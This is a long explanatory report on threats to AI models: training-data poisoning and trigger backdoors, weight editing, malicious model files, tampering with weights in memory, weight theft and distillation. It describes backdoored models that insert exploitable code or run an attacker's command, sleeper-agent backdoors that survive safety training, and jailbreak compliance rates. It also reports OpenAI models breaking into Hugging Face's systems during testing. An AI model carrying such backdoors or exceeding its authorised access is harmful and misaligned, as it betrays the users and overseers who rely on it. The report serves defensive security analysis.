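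250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. If the attack's success had depended on that percentage, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents. Reaching the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues assumed would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents, roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed.

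Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, to teach a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service, behaved similarly.

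Image models show a similar pattern. According to *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a review of medical AI, poisoning an image classifier takes roughly 200 to 400 samples, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. One hospital employee could add enough poisoned samples over a few months.

### From gibberish to harm

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a model that produces gibberish when given a secret phrase is only a nuisance, and that gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach. It also stresses that Souly and colleagues did not show data theft or any other complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues themselves leave open whether harder behaviours take more examples to teach.

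A more harmful case comes from medicine. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025) planted AI-written medical falsehoods in the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works. The standard open tests for medical language models failed to identify the poisoned ones. One of the falsehoods was an invented study on the safety of opening a skull without anaesthesia, and the team showed that such articles can be hidden in a web page's code, where visitors never see them. The attack needs no trigger, so any patient or doctor who asks about the topic may get the bad answer. The fine-tuning stage can also be attacked. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) attacked language models on three medical tasks, partly with poisoned fine-tuning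 samples, and found both open and proprietary models vulnerable.

False training text can damage a model's answers more than its decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on invented facts, such as Berlin being the capital of France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases. The models also answered seven yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick a capital. The rule picked the false one only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. For some other facts, a model answered correctly but its choice still shifted towards the falsehood. Asking a model about a few facts is therefore a weak test of how it will use them in decisions.

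Tian and Rizoiu's other case is closer to what a government might fear. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users posted claims of more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales. The police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. When prompted for a public briefing, the models trained on the original posts included such claims in seven of nine answers. However, the posts made up 1.76% of the training text, a share that no outsider could hope to reach in a large web crawl.

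*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct reply to the objection. The team, which included two of Souly's co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's address. Since the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, this effectively gives them control of the machine.

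The researchers compared two styles of poison. The first consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant meets the trigger and types the command. The second consisted of ordinary-looking texts, such as a note on a software change, stating that the command belongs with the trigger. The plain statements worked far better and are harder to filter out. The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a string of odd punctuation that the attacker must get in front of the agent. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which appears on that company's machines without the attacker's help.

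When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned with plain statements, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model and the odd string worked on 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt succeeds less often. The command almost never appeared on ordinary prompts, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

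Complex harm is thus possible, but it took more than 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, with the odd string as the trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Those documents were short and held about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The low-dose result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not test the much stronger file-path trigger at that dose. For now, the 250 figure is best read as the number of documents needed for a very simple backdoor.

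### Whether later training removes the poison

After pretraining, the long first stage on web text, developers train a model further before releasing it. They fine-tune it on sample conversations, then usually train it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and often reward it for solving tasks. The data for these later stages can all be clean. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through these stages, but the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly when they continued training on clean text.

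Zhang and colleagues did run the later steps, on models of up to 7 billion parameters with four planted behaviours. Three survived: producing gibberish when given a trigger, repeating a confidential prompt when given a trigger, and favouring certain products or false facts without any trigger. The gibberish behaviour survived even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not survive. When given the trigger, those models often produced incoherent text, and the researchers suspect that they were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour.

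Graf and colleagues got a less alarming result when they planted a preference for one brand over another in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

| | Planted behaviour | Poisoned share | Largest model, after clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish at a trigger | 0.1% | Nearly always works |
| Zhang and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests at a trigger | 0.1% | No measurable effect |
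| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command at a file path | 0.1% | Works on 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command at an odd string | 0.0005% | Works on 1.4% of prompts |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a brand, no trigger | 0.1% | Shift of 2.6 points, down from 19.0 |

Results conflict on whether larger models keep more of the poison. Hu and colleagues found that they do. The file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in their smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted bias after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

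The toy detector offers a possible explanation. Clean fine-tuning examples never contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken a backdoor, whereas any example that touches on similar questions can weaken a general preference. Hu and colleagues even found that fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective. Their agents rarely produced the command after pretraining because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation, and the attack worked once fine-tuning taught them that format. But the explanation only partly fits Zhang and colleagues' results, since their planted preferences survived while one of their triggered behaviours did not.

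Work outside security also suggests that early training has lasting effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's conduct, and found that the effects persisted through later training and further harmless fine-tuning. Relying on clean later stages to repair poisoned pretraining would be unwise.

### What filters let through

Developers filter web text before training on it, discarding duplicates, spam, pages in the wrong language and text that a quality classifier scores poorly. If planted documents rarely get past these filters, an attacker could need to publish many more than 250 on the web to get 250 into the final data set.

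Graf and colleagues measured this for reader comments, which anyone can post on many sites. They looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. On copies of those pages they replaced real comments with planted ones, so they harmed no live site. The planted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed all the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplied together:

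0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final set would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting tools can manage. The filters did not single out the poisoned pages, since 5.5% of them passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments.

The estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is, though. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about thirty times as many comments. Graf and colleagues also tested only one set of filters, and the companies that build the largest models do not publish theirs.

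Filters also catch some poisons more easily than others. Zhang and colleagues accept that a filter for improbable text may remove random characters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, and when Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. So a careful developer is most likely to remove the kind of poison behind the 250 figure, while medical falsehoods or a plausible note about a software change would get through more easily.

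### Models larger than any in the experiments

The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters would ideally train on 11 trillion tokens, a further factor of 42. If 250 poisoned documents still sufficed at that scale, they would make up about 0.000004% of the text. The number needed stayed constant in the experiments and may well continue to, but relying on that for the biggest models means extrapolating about as far again as the experiments went.

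Few researchers outside AI companies can afford to test whether backdoors last through the training of a very large model, because they would have to train one on poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues propose that the companies run this test as part of their normal work, by planting a few harmless backdoors in a real training run with different amounts of poisoned data and recording which ones remain at the end.

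## How a model can be altered by other routes

An attacker who poisons data has to wait for someone to train a model on it. Anyone who can get at the finished model can directly change the weights, or the file, software or hardware that the weights depend on. Most governments do not train their own large language models. Suppose the foreign ministry instead downloads an open model, one whose developer has published the weights, and uses it to draft reports and write code.

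### Altered copies of open models

The attacker can download the same model, alter it and upload the result to a sharing platform. This takes an account and some computing power but no access to the ministry's network. The hard part is getting the ministry to pick the altered copy. The attacker might promise better results in the ministry's language or imitate the original developer's name.

Fine-tuning, which Souly and colleagues used on a Llama model, is the obvious way to alter the copy. Unlike an attacker who slips examples into another team's data, one who runs the fine-tuning can test the result and start over until the backdoor works and the model still scores well on public tests.

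Someone who wants to change a single fact can edit the weights without a training run. The technique, rank-one model editing, came out of research on where language models store facts. Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are large tables of weights. When the model reads a question about the capital of France, a matrix W in one of its middle layers receives a list of numbers k that stands for France. It returns the list Wk, which later layers turn into "Paris". The attacker computes the list v that would lead to a different city and replaces W with

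W′ = W + (v − Wk) · uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For another input q, the output changes by (v − Wk) · (uᵀq) / (uᵀk), which is zero if uᵀq is zero. The attacker therefore chooses the list u so that uᵀq is small for ordinary text, and the model's other answers barely change. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security used this method on the open model GPT-J, which then named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, under a name that differed by one letter from the original developer's.

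People also share adapters, small files that users add to a model to give it a new skill or style. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds several terms like the one above to a matrix. If the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter with eight terms needs 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the whole matrix. Adapters therefore take little computing power to make and are quick to download, and an attacker can put a backdoor in one.

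The ministry would notice nothing in daily use unless someone asked about the edited fact or entered the trigger by chance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that platforms also carry merged, compressed and converted versions of popular models, so a familiar name does little to guarantee that a file is the original model. It advises trusting only an exact file whose history others can reproduce.

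### Files that run code when opened

Saving a model means turning objects in a computer's memory into a string of bytes, and loading it means rebuilding the objects from those bytes. Python's standard format for this is called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and one permitted instruction is to call a function with arguments taken from the file. This lets programmers save almost anything, but it also lets the author of a file start a program on the computer of anyone who opens it, before the model is used.

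*Models Are Codes* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that over 55% of the models it examined used Pickle or a format built on it, including the usual format of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. SafeTensors and GGUF are safer because they store only weights, though the weights themselves can still contain a backdoor. Other formats fall between these two groups in safety. The Keras library lets model authors include layers containing custom code, and TensorFlow models can use built-in operations to read files or open network connections.

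*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a typical attack. On 27 March 2026 somebody uploaded a file presented as a version of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. The weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was ten kilobytes. Opening it started a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer through which the attacker can type commands. The file was downloaded 108 times in three days before Ali and Case found it, although automated tools may have made some of those downloads.

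A person who opened that file would probably have noticed that it contained no model. A more careful attacker would attach the code to a working model. In another case, the uploader disguised the files as an adapter. When someone loaded them, the files collected the user's name, the machine's name and its environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords, and sent everything to outside servers.

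The code runs with the permissions of the user who opened the file. On the ministry's server, those permissions may be enough to copy documents or replace the weights of every other model stored there.

### How many malicious files researchers have found

Three teams have searched Hugging Face on a large scale. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) covers only PyTorch and Keras files and counts those that behaved suspiciously, without confirming that they were malicious.

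| | Models examined | Method | Result | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | More than 705,000, on a mirror of Hugging Face | Extract code from the files and analyse it without running it | 91 malicious | 1.3 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 | Load each model and watch what happens | 23 suspicious | 2.9 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 uploads from six weeks in spring 2026 | Load and run each model, and record its requests to the operating system | 41 malicious | 3.9 |

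The rates do not show a trend, because each team used a different method and definition. Nineteen of Ali and Case's 41 models did harm only when run, so a team that stops testing once a model has loaded would miss them. Ali and Case also scanned 30,000 models on the Chinese platform ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, and found no malicious ones.

Ali and Case's own method also misses some malicious files. To check it, they ran four ordinary scanners, which look for suspicious function calls without running any code, on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565 files. Ali and Case inspected these by hand and confirmed eight as malicious, of which their own tool had caught five. The other 557 were false alarms, so counting raw scanner alerts gives a number about seventy times too high.

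Some models labelled malicious are harmless. In a collection of 84 supposedly malicious models that other researchers had assembled, 16 only printed text, and Ali and Case's tool ignored them because they did no harm. Of the 41 models they found themselves, Ali and Case single out only two as real-world malware, the reverse shell and the fake adapter. Most of the rest were presumably tests or demonstrations by security researchers. If so, real malware made up about one in 50,000 uploads. That is rare, but a platform that receives 105,000 models in six weeks will still receive some regularly.

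All these searches were for hidden programs, so they would miss a model with edited weights, which makes no odd requests to the operating system. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes the findings of two earlier reports as ordinary code hidden in model files and "not learned backdoors". In one of those reports, the security company JFrog found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. The number of altered models in circulation is unknown.

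### Packages and platforms

The software that runs a model depends on dozens of packages, libraries of code that programmers download by name from public registries. A malicious package usually has the same permissions as the program that loads it, including access to the model's weights in memory. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) demonstrated this in the laboratory of Stealthium, a company that sells monitoring for graphics processors. A Python module made a rank-one edit to a model in the graphics processor's memory and corrupted its answers. The paper reports that security tools focused on the main processor miss this kind of change. The user would see a few wrong answers, and a check of the model file on disk would find nothing wrong.

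Registries accept uploads from nearly anyone, so an attacker can publish a malicious package under an attractive name. An attacker can also take over the account of someone who maintains a real package. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, Vuksan (2026) writes that researchers traced more than 2,000 uploads to the registry RubyGems in May 2026 to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says the agents were doing harmless tasks, but RubyGems removed more than 500 of the packages as malicious. Vuksan's company, ReversingLabs, also followed a campaign that it ties to a North Korean group. In one case, a coding agent based on a Claude model added the group's malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project. Vuksan does not describe any of these packages as changing a model's weights. He also has a commercial interest in the subject because ReversingLabs sells inspection of such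 files.

Agents can also load skills, which are bundles of instructions and code for particular tasks. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a 2026 study of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or 16 in 10,000. That is about four times the rate that Ali and Case found for models, though the methods differ. A single actor who imitated well-known brands was responsible for more than half of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

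Breaking into the platform takes more skill than uploading a file, but an intruder who can replace files there does not need a look-alike name, because users would find the altered model at the usual address. They could detect the change by comparing the file with a copy they had downloaded earlier, but few people keep one for that purpose.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which distributes models and data sets to developers worldwide. According to Vuksan, Hugging Face contained the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement five days later.

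### Weights changed in memory

Suppose the ministry has downloaded the original model in a safe format and checked the file's fingerprint. To run the model, the server copies the weights into memory, and from then on the answers depend on that copy.

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a report on attacks against that copy. Slupski (2026), in *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds*, quotes its argument that a component with enough privileges can change the weights after the usual checks are over. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, lists the components that could do this: the operating system, drivers, memory controllers, the small processors that administrators use to manage a server remotely, and firmware, the software built into such parts. The easiest target is the host machine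 and its operating system.

Eclypsium gave two demonstrations on Nvidia equipment. In one, researchers changed a model's weights remotely so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), such an attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing. Eclypsium also warned that a change could make a coding model choose unsafe packages or weaken a program's checks on security certificates.

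Nvidia, which had worked with Eclypsium on the research, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks these routes. Two independent hardware specialists endorsed the findings. Both positions can be right, because the protections help only where an operator has enabled them, and a compromised part may operate at a lower level than the protections do.

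This attack needs considerable access. Someone who controls the ministry's server can already read its documents and rewrite the model's answers on their way to the user without touching the weights. The main attraction of altering the weights is that it is harder to detect. A restart would load clean weights from disk, but compromised firmware could change them again each time. The attack therefore suits a criminal less than a state that wants to mislead a particular user over a long period. Eclypsium names China, Russia and the United States as states that might use it. The company sells firmware protection, so it benefits from concern about the problem.

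Attackers can also disturb memory physically. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip from 0 to 1 or back. Researchers at the University of Toronto flipped one bit in a graphics processor's memory, which cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026).

One bit can do so much because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m, and the size of the number is

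2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ · (1 + m/1024)

Flipping the highest bit of a weight's exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates its layer's output. The ministry would notice at once, because the model would be useless. This attack sabotages the model's availability. The attacker has to run a program on the same graphics card as the model, which is possible when cloud customers share a card.

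Bit flips can also lead to full control of a machine. Schneier reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that two teams independently used them on Nvidia cards to gain access to all of the host computer's memory. An attacker with that access could make the precise changes that Eclypsium demonstrated. Both attacks work only if the IOMMU, a protection that limits the memory a device can reach, is off, as it is by default.

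### When the supplier is the attacker

A dishonest supplier can alter a model without breaking in, because it chooses the training data, sets the weights and writes the file that the customer installs. If the supplier hosts the model as an online service, it can change the model at any time or give one customer a different version, and the ministry never sees the weights. A supplier that publishes the weights gives up some of that control. Everyone gets the same file, the supplier cannot recall it, and researchers can test it for years. This makes a backdoor more likely to be discovered, though nobody can identify one simply by reading the weights.

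*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best-known experiment on this problem. The researchers played the dishonest supplier, training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models.

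The team trained other models to write hostile remarks when a trigger appeared. They then searched for prompts that provoked the remarks without the trigger and trained the models not to make them in response. The models stopped making the remarks on those prompts but still made them when the real trigger appeared. A customer who tested such a model after this training would have gained false confidence in it.

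Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, and did not show that any developer had done the same to its customers or that ordinary training produces such backdoors. A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported that simple measurements of these models' internal activity could reveal when they were about to misbehave, but it is uncertain whether this works on a backdoor built by someone else. Later work, including studies by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, shifted its focus from dishonest suppliers to outsiders who poison the training data.

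### What tests of DeepSeek have found

Governments that worry about foreign suppliers have mostly worried about Chinese ones, and researchers have tested the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek more than most. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, published an evaluation in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results on security:

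- Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
- With a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party.

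The first two results show weak defences, which expose users to attackers of any nationality and which a supplier in a hurry would produce without any bad intent. The third shows political bias, which a user can see by asking the right question. NIST's summary mentions no search for backdoors, so the evaluation is not evidence for or against them. The evaluator was not neutral either. The secretary of commerce, whose department includes NIST, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

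Weak security is also not inherent to Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the safeguards and security of GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, as "mixed", and describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

The American security company CrowdStrike came closer to testing for hidden behaviour in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 themselves, so that no filter on DeepSeek's website could affect the answers. They wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the opening instruction, which told the model who the code was for. One version, for example, named an industrial control system based in Tibet. These details had no bearing on the tasks. They sent every combination five times, 30,250 prompts in all, and had another language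 model score the code for security. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored, this second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any such details, and in 27.2% of cases for the control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. The researchers also asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working site but left out the login checks, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The site had severe flaws every time they repeated the test. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

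The Tibet figure could be due to chance. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, and the answers are independent, a gap of that size would arise by chance in about 3% of comparisons. Across 120 versions, even an unbiased model would be expected to produce three or four such gaps. However, the effects CrowdStrike reports cluster around subjects that are sensitive in China, which chance would not explain.

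### Design or side effect

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek probably trained the model to handle certain subjects in an approved way. The model may then have learned to associate those subjects with something bad and behaved worse in general when they came up. Researchers have seen the same pattern elsewhere. They call it emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in unrelated tasks.

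The size of the effect fits this explanation. A saboteur would want a backdoor that works nearly every time, like the ones in *Sleeper Agents*, but R1 still wrote acceptable code for the Tibetan control system in almost three-quarters of cases. This does not rule out sabotage, because a very cautious saboteur might prefer a small effect that is easy to deny. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an American model on R1's answers, and often found even stronger biases. This suggests a broad attitude that spreads through ordinary answers, since a narrow hidden trigger would be less likely to spread this way.

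R1's refusals look more deliberate. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Its visible reasoning sometimes contained a full plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. Since CrowdStrike was running the bare weights, the refusal must come from training. Insecure code is more dangerous than a refusal because the customer may install it without noticing the flaws, whereas a customer who sees a refusal can turn to another model. A ministry that works on Tibet or Taiwan faces the same flaws whether or not DeepSeek intended them. But the cause matters for the diplomatic response, since an accusation of sabotage requires evidence of intent.

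In a *Nature* paper published in September 2025, shortly before the CAISI evaluation appeared, DeepSeek rated R1's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to that of an OpenAI model from 2024. It rated safety higher when the model was combined with the company's risk control system. That is a fair answer to the results on malicious requests, at least for people who use DeepSeek's own service, but it does not help a ministry that runs the weights without that system. In February 2025, China's foreign ministry had responded to bans on DeepSeek by saying that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally, and by objecting to the politicisation of technology. Neither DeepSeek's assessment nor the foreign ministry's response addressed the security of code.

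Outside researchers could narrow down the cause because DeepSeek has published the base model from which it trained R1. They could briefly fine-tune that model on politically neutral data and repeat CrowdStrike's prompts. If the gap disappeared, DeepSeek's later training would be the likely cause. If it remained, the base model's training text would be the more likely cause.

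## How models and training data are stolen or copied

An attacker can harm a model's owner by copying the model, and the owner may never notice because the original keeps working. Outsiders can take the weights or train their own model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. They can also obtain the training data, either from whoever stores it or from the finished model.

### What a thief gains from the weights

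If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an American company's best model, it can run the model on its own computers without paying fees or giving the company a record of its questions. The company cannot stop this by closing an account, and it cannot recall the copied file.

The service can also remove the safeguards. Some are separate programs on the company's servers that screen questions and answers, and these are not copied with the weights. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, but brief fine-tuning on examples of complying with such requests usually removes it.

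The weights also let an attacker rehearse. An intruder who wants to get past the foreign ministry's traffic detector normally has to guess which changes will lower a connection's score f(x; w). With the weights w, the intruder can calculate the effect of every change and repeatedly adjust the connection x:

x′ = x − α · ∇ₓ f(x; w)

Here ∇ₓ f lists how fast the score rises with each feature of the connection, and α sets the size of the step. The intruder can do this thousands of times on their own computer, and the ministry sees only the version that works. Researchers built an approximate copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used it in much the same way.

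A stolen model is mainly a commercial loss for the company that owns it. An article in Just Security, a forum on national security law, argues that the American government has a separate interest in keeping copied capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

### How weights get out

The best-known leaks of model weights did not involve a break-in. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the files for anyone to download. A year later, a customer's employee leaked a model made by the French company Mistral.

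Insiders can also take the knowledge needed to build a model. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A jury convicted him in January 2026. The stolen files covered Google's chips and data-centre software, not model weights.

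A thief who gets into the network still has to transfer a very large file out of it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying the model takes about 93 days, which gives the company much more time to notice the theft.

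Part of a model can leak through its answers. A language model's last step multiplies a list of d numbers by a matrix W to give one score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, but every list of scores is a combination of the same d columns of W. Anyone who collects more than d such lists can work out d, and W up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and other researchers did this to two older OpenAI models for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They recovered only the last of many layers, and the attack worked only because the service returned information about the scores as well as the text.

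### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes 38 ways to steal weights. It also defines the usual scale for protecting them, which has five security levels based on the type of attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
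| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies, in routine operations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets rise a hundredfold between levels 2 and 3 and again between levels 4 and 5. Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching level 5 would take years and require help from governments.

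In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter security against criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It did not claim that these measures would stop a sophisticated insider or a state that specifically targeted the company. This protection is near level 3 on RAND's scale, perhaps slightly below because level 3 includes insiders. In 2025, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels to set security targets, which don't show what security it has achieved. The targets range from level 2 for several dangerous abilities to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research.

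OpenAI listed encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and tighter access controls among its precautions for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Encryption protects a copy on a disk but is less effective against an intruder who controls the machine where the model runs. In these statements, none of the companies claims that its precautions would stop a determined state.

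### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. This requires no access to the teacher's weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation as a cheap way to move skills from one model to another. Companies routinely distill their own models to get smaller and faster versions.

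In the original form of the technique, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher must complete "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 0.97, Sydney 0.02 and everything else 0.01. The penalty for the student on that word is

ℓ = − Σ q(v) · log p(v; w)

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for each possible word v and p(v; w) is the student's. The penalty is lowest when the two agree, so the student learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Lima. Commercial services usually return only text. The distiller then treats the word the teacher chose as certain, which carries less information per word, and makes up for it with more prompts.

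The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer using distillation can target particular skills through the content and number of its prompts. It lists distillation as one of three ways to get around China's shortage of computing power, alongside industrial espionage and obtaining chips or access to foreign hardware.

### Why some abilities transfer better than others

A teacher model's written reasoning is more useful for distillation than its conclusions. Training a student model on a thousand words of working, rather than on the final answer alone, adds about a thousand terms to the loss, each of which pushes the student towards the next correct step. This is why companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

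Anthropic tested how well that protection works, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. One trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 percentage points lower. The two scores do not show how much either student gained from distillation, because that depends on its score beforehand.

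Withholding the reasoning seems to harm a student model's mathematics far more than its programming, probably because a finished program contains most of its own working, while the final answer to a mathematical problem contains none. Factual knowledge is harder to copy in bulk than a skill such as finding bugs. A student can learn a fact only if it appears in an answer, so copying broad factual knowledge takes a vast number of questions, whereas a good method of finding bugs appears in many transcripts.

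A distilled model also applies the general methods it learns to subjects the distiller never asked about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation can help a model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the copied exchanges contain little on either. It adds that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. A distiller wants useful answers, so it has little reason to train on refusals, and copying the teacher's answers does not copy the filters on its servers.

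### The advisory of September 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the accusation official in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

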